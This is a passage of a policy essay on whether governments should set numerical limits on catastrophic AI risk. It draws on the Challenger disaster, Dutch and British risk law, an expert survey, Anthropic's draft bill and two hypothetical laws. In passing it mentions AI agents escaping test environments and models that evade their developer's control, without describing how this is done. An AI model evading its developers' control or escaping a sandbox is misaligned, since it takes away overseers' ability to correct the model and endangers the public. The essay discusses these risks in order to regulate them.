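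Suppose an AI developer's managers and engineers were split in the same way, and the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator accepted the managers' figure, the public would hear that the company was well within the limit, and few people would learn that its own engineers put the risk a hundred times higher than the limit.

Still, both premises face objections, and some of the evidence for those objections comes from the shuttle. People estimating its risk could use data from earlier rocket flights as well as their own judgement. A safety officer at the launch range told Feynman that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. This reasoning was crude, but it was enough to show that the managers were wrong by a very large factor. AI has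 no similar record of catastrophes, and the closest substitute is the record of smaller failures, such as agents escaping from a test environment.

The second premise depends on the idea that a number made people forget how little NASA knew, but the confidence of NASA's managers did not come from a careful calculation. When Feynman's colleagues asked where it came from, NASA replied that the probability of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that the agency had turned against numerical risk analysis in the 1960s, after a General Electric study put the chance of a successful Moon landing at under 5 percent. Officials feared that such figures would harm the programme.

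NASA also made the danger look legitimate without using a probability. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those flights had returned safely, managers classed the damage as an acceptable risk and kept flying. Feynman could refute the figure of 1 in 100,000 with simple arithmetic, because it implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He could not have refuted "acceptable" this way, because it implied no failure rate.

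But Feynman did his arithmetic after seven people had died. One of them was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, and Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. The case therefore supports the critics on one point, which is that when an institution wants to proceed, its managers can produce a tiny probability with almost no evidence, and outsiders may not examine the figure until something goes wrong. A regulator that approved the figure without hearing from the engineers would make this problem worse.

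### How much room the choice leaves

The complaint about industry influence concerns the limit itself, which would be open to lobbying even if everyone could estimate risk perfectly. It also has three premises:

1. Precedents from other industries can justify a very wide range of limits.
2. Companies have more influence over the choice within that range than the people who would bear the risk.
3. People who see only the approved number can't tell whether lobbying moved it.

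According to this charge, the approved number will be more lenient than the public would have chosen but will still carry the public's authority.

There is strong evidence for the wide range. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveyed how other industries treat accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. It suggests that the maximum tolerable frequency should lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. The upper figure is a million times the lower. The figures are generally a hundred times lower still for risks that regulators could treat as broadly acceptable, with little need for further reduction.

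A regulator who began in the middle of this range might propose 1 in 10 million. If companies persuaded her to adopt 1 in 100,000 instead, the permitted risk would rise a hundredfold, and she could still cite respectable precedents. The invented limit in the earlier examples, 1 in 10,000 for events that kill more than 50, would let all of a developer's permitted risk come from events that kill 1,000 or more. In that case, the limit would be at the most lenient end of the range.

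The objection is that the range mixes very different activities, and a regulator who had to say which industry AI most resembled would have much less freedom to choose a number within it. The range also excludes some numbers. The IAPS analysis concluded that the thresholds in Anthropic's policy at the time were probably too lenient for any part of the range, and it recommended stricter ones. Making that criticism required outside figures for comparison.

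The second premise fits what economists have long said about regulation. A company may gain or lose billions of dollars from a rule, while each member of the public has a small stake and little reason to study it. Companies also know the most about their own models. But companies don't always win. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a series of defeats for the industry's campaign for a single national standard, including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act.

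As for the third premise, the public can't tell from the figure alone who shaped it. They would also need the drafts, the meeting records and the regulator's stated reasons for departing from the first proposal. That is true of any regulation, but when the regulation sets a number, anyone who obtained those papers could see exactly how far it had moved in the companies' favor.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on displaced thresholds

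Critics of official risk numbers sometimes cite work that at least partly supports the opposite view. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the industry. The paper is mainly about the military use of general-purpose AI models.

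Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk, suggested that the upper bound on the risk from nuclear power should be about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it society will bear. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts make that decision themselves.

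Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this is happening with AI. Governments haven't agreed on how much risk to tolerate, so companies set their own limits, and they justify lower standards by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. The companies also use terms from safety engineering but change their meaning. In older industries, a safety case has to show that a system meets a target set by someone else, but Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target. They call the result a "veneer of safety", because the company appears to follow established practice when it has chosen its own standard.

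They complain that the lack of enforceable public thresholds has led to "implicit acceptance of arbitrary risk tolerances" chosen by people with an interest in the outcome. Much of their objection would be met if a legislature chose the number after open debate, but not if an agency accepted a number that a company wrote. That approval might make matters worse by making the company's choice look democratic.

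They would probably also distrust the kind of number that supporters usually have in mind, a single yearly limit on everything a developer does, because they maintain that engineers can judge safety only for a specific use in a specific setting. They somewhat overstate the role of democracy when they say that broad democratic deliberation produced most American safety thresholds. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft comes from an advisory circular, and appointed commissioners adopted the nuclear safety goals. Official thresholds have often had less democratic support than the ideal Starr described.

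### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest recent case of a company proposing a number for its own regulation appeared in October 2026. Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing a draft federal bill to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished, confidential document of 37 pages that never mentions Anthropic by name. The company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

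The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days, and would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. It would also let the government stop a model under certain conditions:

- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
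- The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft does not instruct the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

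The 50 deaths and the $1 billion are severity thresholds that restrict when the government can act, not how much risk a developer may impose. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model creates a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Under a risk number of 1 in 10,000, the developer would be breaking the law. Under the draft, the harm would easily meet the severity threshold, but the department would also have to convince a judge that the risk was imminent, and 3 in 10,000 over a year might not qualify. If the judge wasn't convinced, the developer could carry on without having exceeded any legal limit.

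Under the draft, the government could not stop a model that was almost certain to help someone kill 30 people, because 30 deaths are too few. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that dangers such as AI-powered fraud would not count at any size. The invented risk number would not cover 30 deaths either, but it would leave the government free to deal with them under other laws, whereas the draft would prohibit other federal agencies from suspending a model.

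The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and disclose. A threshold that is too high there means that the public learns too little, whereas in the draft it could mean that officials who know about a danger can't act on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the department would have to argue that something far worse was about to happen.

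Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and attacked in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law and would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent its abuse. But he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

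The concern about abuse has some basis. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he pointed out that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked.

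Cimino's point about liability also matters, because it separates the draft from proposals that would give a compliant developer immunity in court. His claim that export controls and national security powers would remain is harder to accept, because the reported text bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. The June suspension relied on export controls, so it is unclear whether the government could do so again. Calvin argued that the draft would also take powers away from state courts, and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

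The episode partly supports the claim that industry shapes the numbers. A company the law would regulate chose a figure, moved it into a clause where it would protect the company, and showed it privately to legislators. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. However, Congress has not adopted the draft, and Anthropic agreed to change part of it within days of the leak. Critics could quickly explain what was wrong partly because the threshold was a number, and anyone could see that 30 deaths would not meet it.

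Amodei's later proposal doesn't use the draft's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In a November 30 essay, he wrote that the government should be able to block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, adds that states could set stricter rules and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. An "unacceptable risk" standard would give officials more power than the draft's figures, but like the Senate's proposed duty of care, it would leave the tolerable level of risk to be settled case by case.

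### The risks that developers already accept

Supporters answer the charge of laundering by arguing that developers will release models even if the government refuses to approve a number, and that each release exposes the public to some risk. Somebody at the company decides the risk is worth taking, usually without stating how large it is. The people who might die have no say in the decision and may never learn that anyone made it. Koessler and colleagues would rather leave that decision to regulators.

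This is a good answer to Beck's argument about permission. A legislature that sets no limit permits more risk than one that sets a lenient limit, so critics can't object to a limit merely because it permits some risk. The reply also weakens the complaint about guesses, because a manager who releases a model without estimating its risk is guessing too, and nobody can check her guess if she never wrote it down.

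It works less well against the claim that approval makes people feel less responsible. A company that takes a risk without disclosing it has to defend its own judgement when something goes wrong, but a company with official approval can point to the government's judgement instead. Supporters need to show that the information the public gains about the risk is worth more than the excuse the company gains.

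A law could make some of that information public without declaring any level of risk acceptable, by requiring developers to publish their estimates and the dissenting estimates of their engineers. The decisions would no longer be hidden, and no developer could say that the state had agreed with it. But developers would still make the decisions, and supporters of a binding limit are right that disclosure alone would not stop a company that published a figure of 1 in 100 from lawfully going ahead.

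The reply also assumes that the government can accept a risk on the public's behalf. Congress has some claim to do this for Americans, who can vote its members out. But neither an engineered pandemic nor an AI system that had escaped human control would stop at the border. A limit of 1 in 10,000 in American law might make people in Nigeria and India safer than they are with no limit, but it would still expose them to a risk that neither they nor their governments had approved.

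## Design choices that decide which effect prevails

If a government accepts some risk on the public's behalf, the rest of the law matters at least as much as the numerical limit. The same limit of 1 in 10,000 can give victims a strong case or defeat their claims. The outcome depends largely on whether the limit binds the developer, whether the developer must keep reducing risk below it, who sets the limit, who estimates the risk, who may enforce the limit, and how officials revise it.

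### A binding limit or a goal

Dutch law sets binding risk limits for places near hazardous sites. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 23 people. Four years later a government decree limited the risk around chemical plants, fuel depots and similar sites. The risk at a given spot is the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who stood there unprotected all year. For homes, schools and hospitals, it may not exceed 1 in a million, and officials must refuse a permit or zoning plan that would break this limit. For less sensitive buildings, such as small offices, the same figure is only a target that officials can depart from if they give good reasons.

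The Dutch limit applies to a calculated risk. The government prescribes the software and many of the assumptions, so a company and its neighbours should get nearly the same result from the same facts. They can still disagree about the facts, such as how much ammonia a site holds, but an inspector can check those. Residents can ask an administrative court to annul a decision that breaks the limit.

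The limit has also changed what companies do. Many filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas stood too close to houses, and in 2005 the industry agreed to fit its tankers with heat-resistant coatings, which lowered the calculated risk. This shows that a binding limit on a calculated probability can work when the law fixes the method and the hazard is reasonably well understood, though it doesn't prove that the true risk is below 1 in a million.

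The British nuclear figures, 1 in 10,000 a year for unacceptable risk and 1 in a million for broadly acceptable risk, have much less legal force. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, says these figures have "no legal status" and help inspectors decide where to concentrate. A plant whose risk is above 1 in 10,000 a year may continue to operate if the operator shows that it can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down.

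ONR generally relies on rules other than risk numbers to enforce the law. In 2017 a sharp probe punctured a worker's glove at the Sellafield nuclear site and contaminated the worker with plutonium. ONR prosecuted the operator for failing in its general duty to protect employees, and a court fined it £380,000. ONR did not have to prove that anyone's yearly risk of death was above 1 in 10,000. In 2018 inspectors at the Hunterston B power station in Scotland found an estimated 370 cracks in a reactor's graphite core, above the operating limit of 350. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when ONR accepted a new safety case. The crack limit was a measurable proxy for risk, and a similar proxy would make an AI risk limit easier to enforce.

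Both British figures are for the risk to one person, so they don't limit the chance that a plant will kill somebody. ONR's draft has a separate limit for accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per site. The hypothetical AI limit allows a chance ten times as high, 1 in 10,000, although it also covers somewhat smaller events because it applies to any that kill more than 50.

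The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 as a statement of policy. Under these goals, a reactor should not add more than 0.1 percent to either nearby residents' risk of dying in other accidents or their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. NRC staff translate these limits into yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million for accidents and 2 in a million for cancer. They also use a more practical benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, say American operators must show they meet this benchmark, but the safety goals are not licence limits.

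An aspirational goal can still affect enforcement, and not always in the public's favour. After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff considered whether to make operators move used fuel out of cooling pools sooner. They found that the risk from the pools was already far below the safety goals and that the change would not be worth its cost. In 2014 the commissioners agreed, over the chairman's dissent, to drop the idea. The goals helped operators avoid a new rule, although people living near the plants could not have used those goals to sue an operator.

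A non-binding risk goal for AI would do little for accountability, since missing it would not be a violation. It would also give developers a weaker legal defence than a binding limit would, though they could still quote it to reporters. A binding limit would do more both to hold developers accountable and to protect them, so the law's other provisions would matter more.

Experts are divided on how strictly a risk limit should bind. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Participants strongly agreed that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (average 1.46). But the average was exactly zero on whether a developer above a risk threshold should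 be automatically barred from deploying its system. Participants were much more willing to require further scrutiny before deployment (1.49). Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral result mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates.

### A duty to keep reducing risk

A limit alone gives a developer at 0.9 in 10,000 no legal reason to get down to 0.3, and companies may come to aim for the limit. British law deals with this through a separate duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide for inspectors, explains that the duty applies however small the risk is. An operator whose risk is unacceptable can still comply with the duty if it can't practicably do more, and one whose risk is broadly acceptable can break it by neglecting a practicable improvement.

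The duty is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test because an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The law doesn't define the ratio, but a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. If an AI safeguard would prevent $6 million a year in expected harm, Learned Hand's formula would require a developer to spend up to that much on it. A factor of two would raise the limit to $12 million, and a factor of ten to $60 million. ONR uses such calculations to support a mainly qualitative judgement, and it doesn't consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

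A prosecutor can enforce this duty without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. She can point to a safeguard the company didn't adopt, and under British law the company then has to prove that adopting it was not reasonably practicable. She can also prosecute before an accident happens, because exposing people to a foreseeable risk is enough to breach the duty.

The duty would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors usually compare an operator with "relevant good practice", meaning controls that have normally been enough in similar circumstances. ONR's guide acknowledges that this comparison helps less when a risk is novel. The experts in the survey agreed (average 1.13) that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of AI capability. A developer could therefore argue that a missing safeguard was unproven, and a court would have little established practice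 to consult.

ONR does not usually seek further improvements once a risk is below 1 in a million, although the operator's legal duty is unchanged. If an AI regulator did the same, the lower threshold would matter almost as much as the upper one, because the duty would rarely be enforced below it.

A duty that sounds absolute can be worse than one that openly allows companies to consider cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of European law that required makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Commission insisted that this left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certified the devices complained that they no longer knew when companies could stop reducing risk, and some consultants told manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. If AI companies did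 the same, employees and victims would find it harder to learn why managers had rejected a safeguard. A better rule would let developers consider cost but require them to record why they rejected each safeguard.

The survey's participants favoured an upper threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should add safeguards unless the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits (0.90). They disagreed with having only a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and preferred separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

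### Who sets the number

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan reviewed (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard.

The AI experts preferred thresholds set by panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They strongly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), disliked leaving the job to companies for now and giving it to governments later (−1.03), and mildly disagreed with thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). Conflicts of interest were among their greatest concerns, with an average of 1.54 for the statement that these could influence the process.

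Participants were less enthusiastic about asking the general public. Input from the public scored 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions and 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks. Some participants worried that the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute. This concern is reasonable for estimating a risk but weaker for deciding how much risk to accept. A person doesn't need to understand how a model works to have a view on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is too high.

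The survey has limits as evidence. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. The participants came mainly from an OECD network and from prominent AI researchers, and were not a sample of the people who would bear the risk. Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and several of the survey's statements follow that paper's distinctions.

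Even with a mixed panel, an elected body would still need to take responsibility for the number. If a panel of 20 people from companies, universities and charities set the number at 1 in 10,000, voters could not remove any of them. The panel could instead publish a range of options, along with its disagreements, and the legislature could vote on one. The public would then know who had chosen the number and what the alternatives were.

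Ministers who answer to voters can still be slow to set a risk number, or set a lenient one. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce wanted to correct what it considered an overly conservative culture among regulators. According to Out-Law News, it also wanted ministers to issue statutory directions on how regulators should interpret the duty to reduce risk. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. But Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

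### Who estimates the risk and who pays them

A strict limit has little effect if the developer can choose a friendly analyst. The experts in the survey were very concerned that AI companies might downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system had exceeded the threshold.

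Accrediting analysts may not be enough if the company still hires them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Ordinarily, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report pollution within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

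An AI regulator could copy most of this arrangement. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the analysts. Because a probability can't be checked by repeating a measurement, the regulator could give the same model and documents to two teams. If one team estimated 0.8 in 10,000 and the other 4 in 10,000, the regulator could ask them to find the assumption that caused the difference.

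In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations resemble these regulators, but the bill gives them no numerical outcome to meet.

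Competition among private regulators could encourage better testing methods, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator. The main protection against leniency is that the government can observe outcomes. This works well for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes per million miles and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. But a private regulator that wrongly accepted a 5 in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe would probably see no catastrophe for decades. For catastrophic risk numbers, the government would therefore have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped they would provide.

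Another possibility is approval regulation, in which a company can't sell a product until it has run required tests and the government has accepted the results. The FDA regulates new drugs this way. The manufacturer pays for the trials, but the agency decides what they must show and examines the data itself. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider whether this could work for frontier models.

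Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can update a model and other companies can modify it or build it into larger systems, so it is hard to say which product the government has approved. The harms of AI may be so poorly understood that nobody can assign them probabilities. They may also spread beyond the people who use the product, which makes them harder to study in a trial. Many parties may share responsibility for a single system. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they emphasise that governments would first need to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing.

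Their second objection is particularly damaging to a risk number. An agency can refuse a drug because the trial was too weak, without estimating exactly how many people it would kill. An AI agency could likewise refuse a model because the developer had not tested its safeguards properly. If the law required the agency to approve every model with an estimate below 1 in 10,000, officials might have to accept a figure they considered almost meaningless. The law should therefore allow the agency to reject an estimate as too uncertain to use.

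The developer should also keep making its own estimate. Under ONR's draft, the people directly responsible for safety at a nuclear site should own its safety case, because they need it to run the site safely. An AI company that left the estimate entirely to outsiders might treat it as paperwork. An independent team could start with the company's analysis and change the assumptions it found unjustified, and the legal limit would apply to the team's figure.

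### Who may enforce the limit

California's SB 53 leaves civil penalties to the Attorney General. This keeps enforcement consistent, but the Attorney General can decline to act because of cost, politics or a different view of the evidence. Anyone who disagrees then has few ways to challenge the decision.

Dutch law gives outsiders more influence without letting them run the case. A resident affected by a violation can ask the responsible authority to enforce the rule. The courts have held that the authority must do so except in special circumstances, and the resident can appeal if it refuses. A similar rule for AI could require the regulator to answer a request within 60 days and publish its reasons. A watchdog group could then challenge a refusal in court, although an American law would have to address the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury.

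Victims need a separate right to compensation. In Britain, they can't claim damages simply because a company broke its general duty to reduce risk. After a nuclear accident, however, a separate law makes the operator liable for injuries and property damage up to a cap, even if it was not at fault. If a legislature gave victims of AI accidents a similar claim, it could sensibly leave enforcement of an AI risk limit to officials. If victims could neither enforce the limit nor bring such a claim, they would depend entirely on the regulator, even if it was lenient.

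Publicity can support all of these enforcers. The experts in the survey agreed that companies should publicly disclose when they exceed a threshold (0.81). They also agreed that companies should notify an independent public body when they exceed a capability threshold, though participants from the private sector supported this less (0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else).

### How the number is revised

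Officials can weaken a limit or target without changing the number. An earlier revision of the British nuclear principles renamed the "Basic Safety Limit" a "Basic Safety Level". Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* explains that operators could then exceed it if they had an extremely robust argument that they had done everything reasonably practicable. The 2026 draft makes a similar change to the figure at the other end of the scale, 1 in a million. Under ONR's 2025 guide, that figure is an objective that new plants should try to meet where reasonably practicable. The draft renames it a "regulatory focus level" and states that it is not a target.

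In this case the public at least had a chance to notice. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026) reports that ONR held a consultation from July 27 to September 18, open to anyone interested in nuclear safety, and planned to publish the final version in December.

In the United States, the NRC proposed a larger change in July 2026. It would replace the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" with a "graded approach to dose management" and raise some limits on public radiation exposure. The agency still considers the best available model to be one in which risk rises with dose and no dose is known to be completely safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the proposal responds to an order from President Trump. A duty to keep reducing risk can therefore be as vulnerable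 to political pressure as a number, especially if it appears in an agency's rules instead of a statute.

Changing how risk is measured can matter more than changing the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that using marginal risk can produce a "boiling frog" effect if companies keep shifting the baseline. Suppose each new model adds 0.8 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and the regulator includes the previous models in the baseline. Every release would comply with a limit of 1 in 10,000, but after five releases the total added risk would be 4 in 10,000. If officials adopted this baseline after the law had passed, they could allow four times as much added risk without changing the legal limit.

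A legislature also has to avoid the opposite problem, a limit that nobody updates, like the 0.5 rem radiation limit. It could let the regulator tighten the number or the method quickly, but require a public hearing and a legislative vote before either is relaxed. Whenever the method changed, the regulator could publish each developer's risk under both the old and new methods, so people could see whether a lower figure reflected a safer model or only a new calculation.

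### One developer under two laws

Two hypothetical laws show how these choices combine. Both prohibit a developer from creating more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 50 people.

- The Confidential Estimate Act applies the limit to the developer's own central estimate, which only the regulator sees. Compliance is a complete defence in court.
- The Published Estimate Act applies the limit to the 95th percentile of an independent estimate, which the regulator publishes. The developer also has a duty to reduce risk further where practicable, and victims keep their right to claim damages.

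Suppose a developer has a central estimate of 0.8 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 5 in 10,000, and the independent team agrees with both figures. The developer complies with the Confidential Estimate Act but breaches the Published Estimate Act.

The developer "complies," but if its central estimate is a median and the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a 42 percent chance that its true risk is above the limit. To comply with the Published Estimate Act without reducing its uncertainty, the developer would have to cut its risk to a fifth of the current level, bringing its central estimate to 0.16 in 10,000.

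Suppose also that the developer has decided not to buy a monitoring system that costs $2 million a year. The system would cut the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack from 0.4 to 0.1 in 10,000, and the central estimate of total risk from 0.8 to 0.5. If such an attack would kill 10,000 people on average and a court values each life at $10 million, the system would prevent $3 million a year in expected harm, so it would be worth buying even without the stricter British test.

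Before the regulator has acted on the estimate, criminals use the model in a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 200 people. Under the Confidential Estimate Act, the developer shows the court its filing of 0.8 in 10,000. Unless the families can prove that the developer manipulated the estimate, the case ends without the court considering the monitoring system.

Under the Published Estimate Act, the families can use the published figure of 5 in 10,000 as evidence of breach, but it doesn't help them much with causation, which they still have to prove. The developer could argue that its central estimate was below the limit, so it could have complied by running more tests to narrow the range, and that those tests would not have stopped the criminals. The duty to reduce risk gives the families a better argument, because the missing system would have removed three quarters of the risk of this kind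 of attack and so would more likely than not have prevented the deaths.

An engineer learns that managers rejected the monitoring system and wants to report it. Under the Confidential Estimate Act, the decision was legal, so she has no violation to report. If another law protected reports of danger, she might be able to use it, but the company would point out that its risk was within the official limit. Under the Published Estimate Act, she can report a breach of the duty to reduce risk. The regulator already knows that the company is above the limit, but officials learn from her report that it rejected a practicable safeguard.

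If a reporter asks the developer how dangerous its model is, a spokesperson under the Confidential Estimate Act can truthfully answer that the company complies with the government's limit, without mentioning the 5 in 10,000 estimate. Under the Published Estimate Act, the reporter already has that figure and can ask why the model is still running. She might wrongly report the figure as the expected risk, so the regulator should publish the central estimate beside it and explain the difference. The regulator might also have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

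| Event | Confidential Estimate Act | Published Estimate Act | Provisions that make the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that kills 200 | Developer wins by showing its filing | Families can use the filing to prove breach, and the missing safeguard to prove causation | Complete defence or preserved claims; duty to reduce risk |
| Employee reports the rejected safeguard | No violation to report | Report of a breach of the duty | Duty to reduce risk |
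| Reporter asks about the risk | "We comply with the limit" | Reporter can see that the developer is above the limit | Publication; 95th percentile |

The comparison is generous to the Confidential Estimate Act because it assumes the developer estimated honestly. If an independent team's central estimate would have been 3 in 10,000, a developer that filed 0.8 in 10,000 would get the same defence unless somebody discovered the difference.

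The Published Estimate Act is also much stricter, so the industry would have good reason to ask for a higher limit. If legislators raised it to 6 in 10,000, the developer would comply with both laws, and the families could no longer use the published figure to prove that it had exceeded the limit. But they could still sue over the missing monitoring system, and the engineer could still report it. The reporter could see both the developer's estimate and how far the legislature had raised the limit. Under the Confidential Estimate Act, none of them could do any of this, even though its limit would be one-sixth as high.
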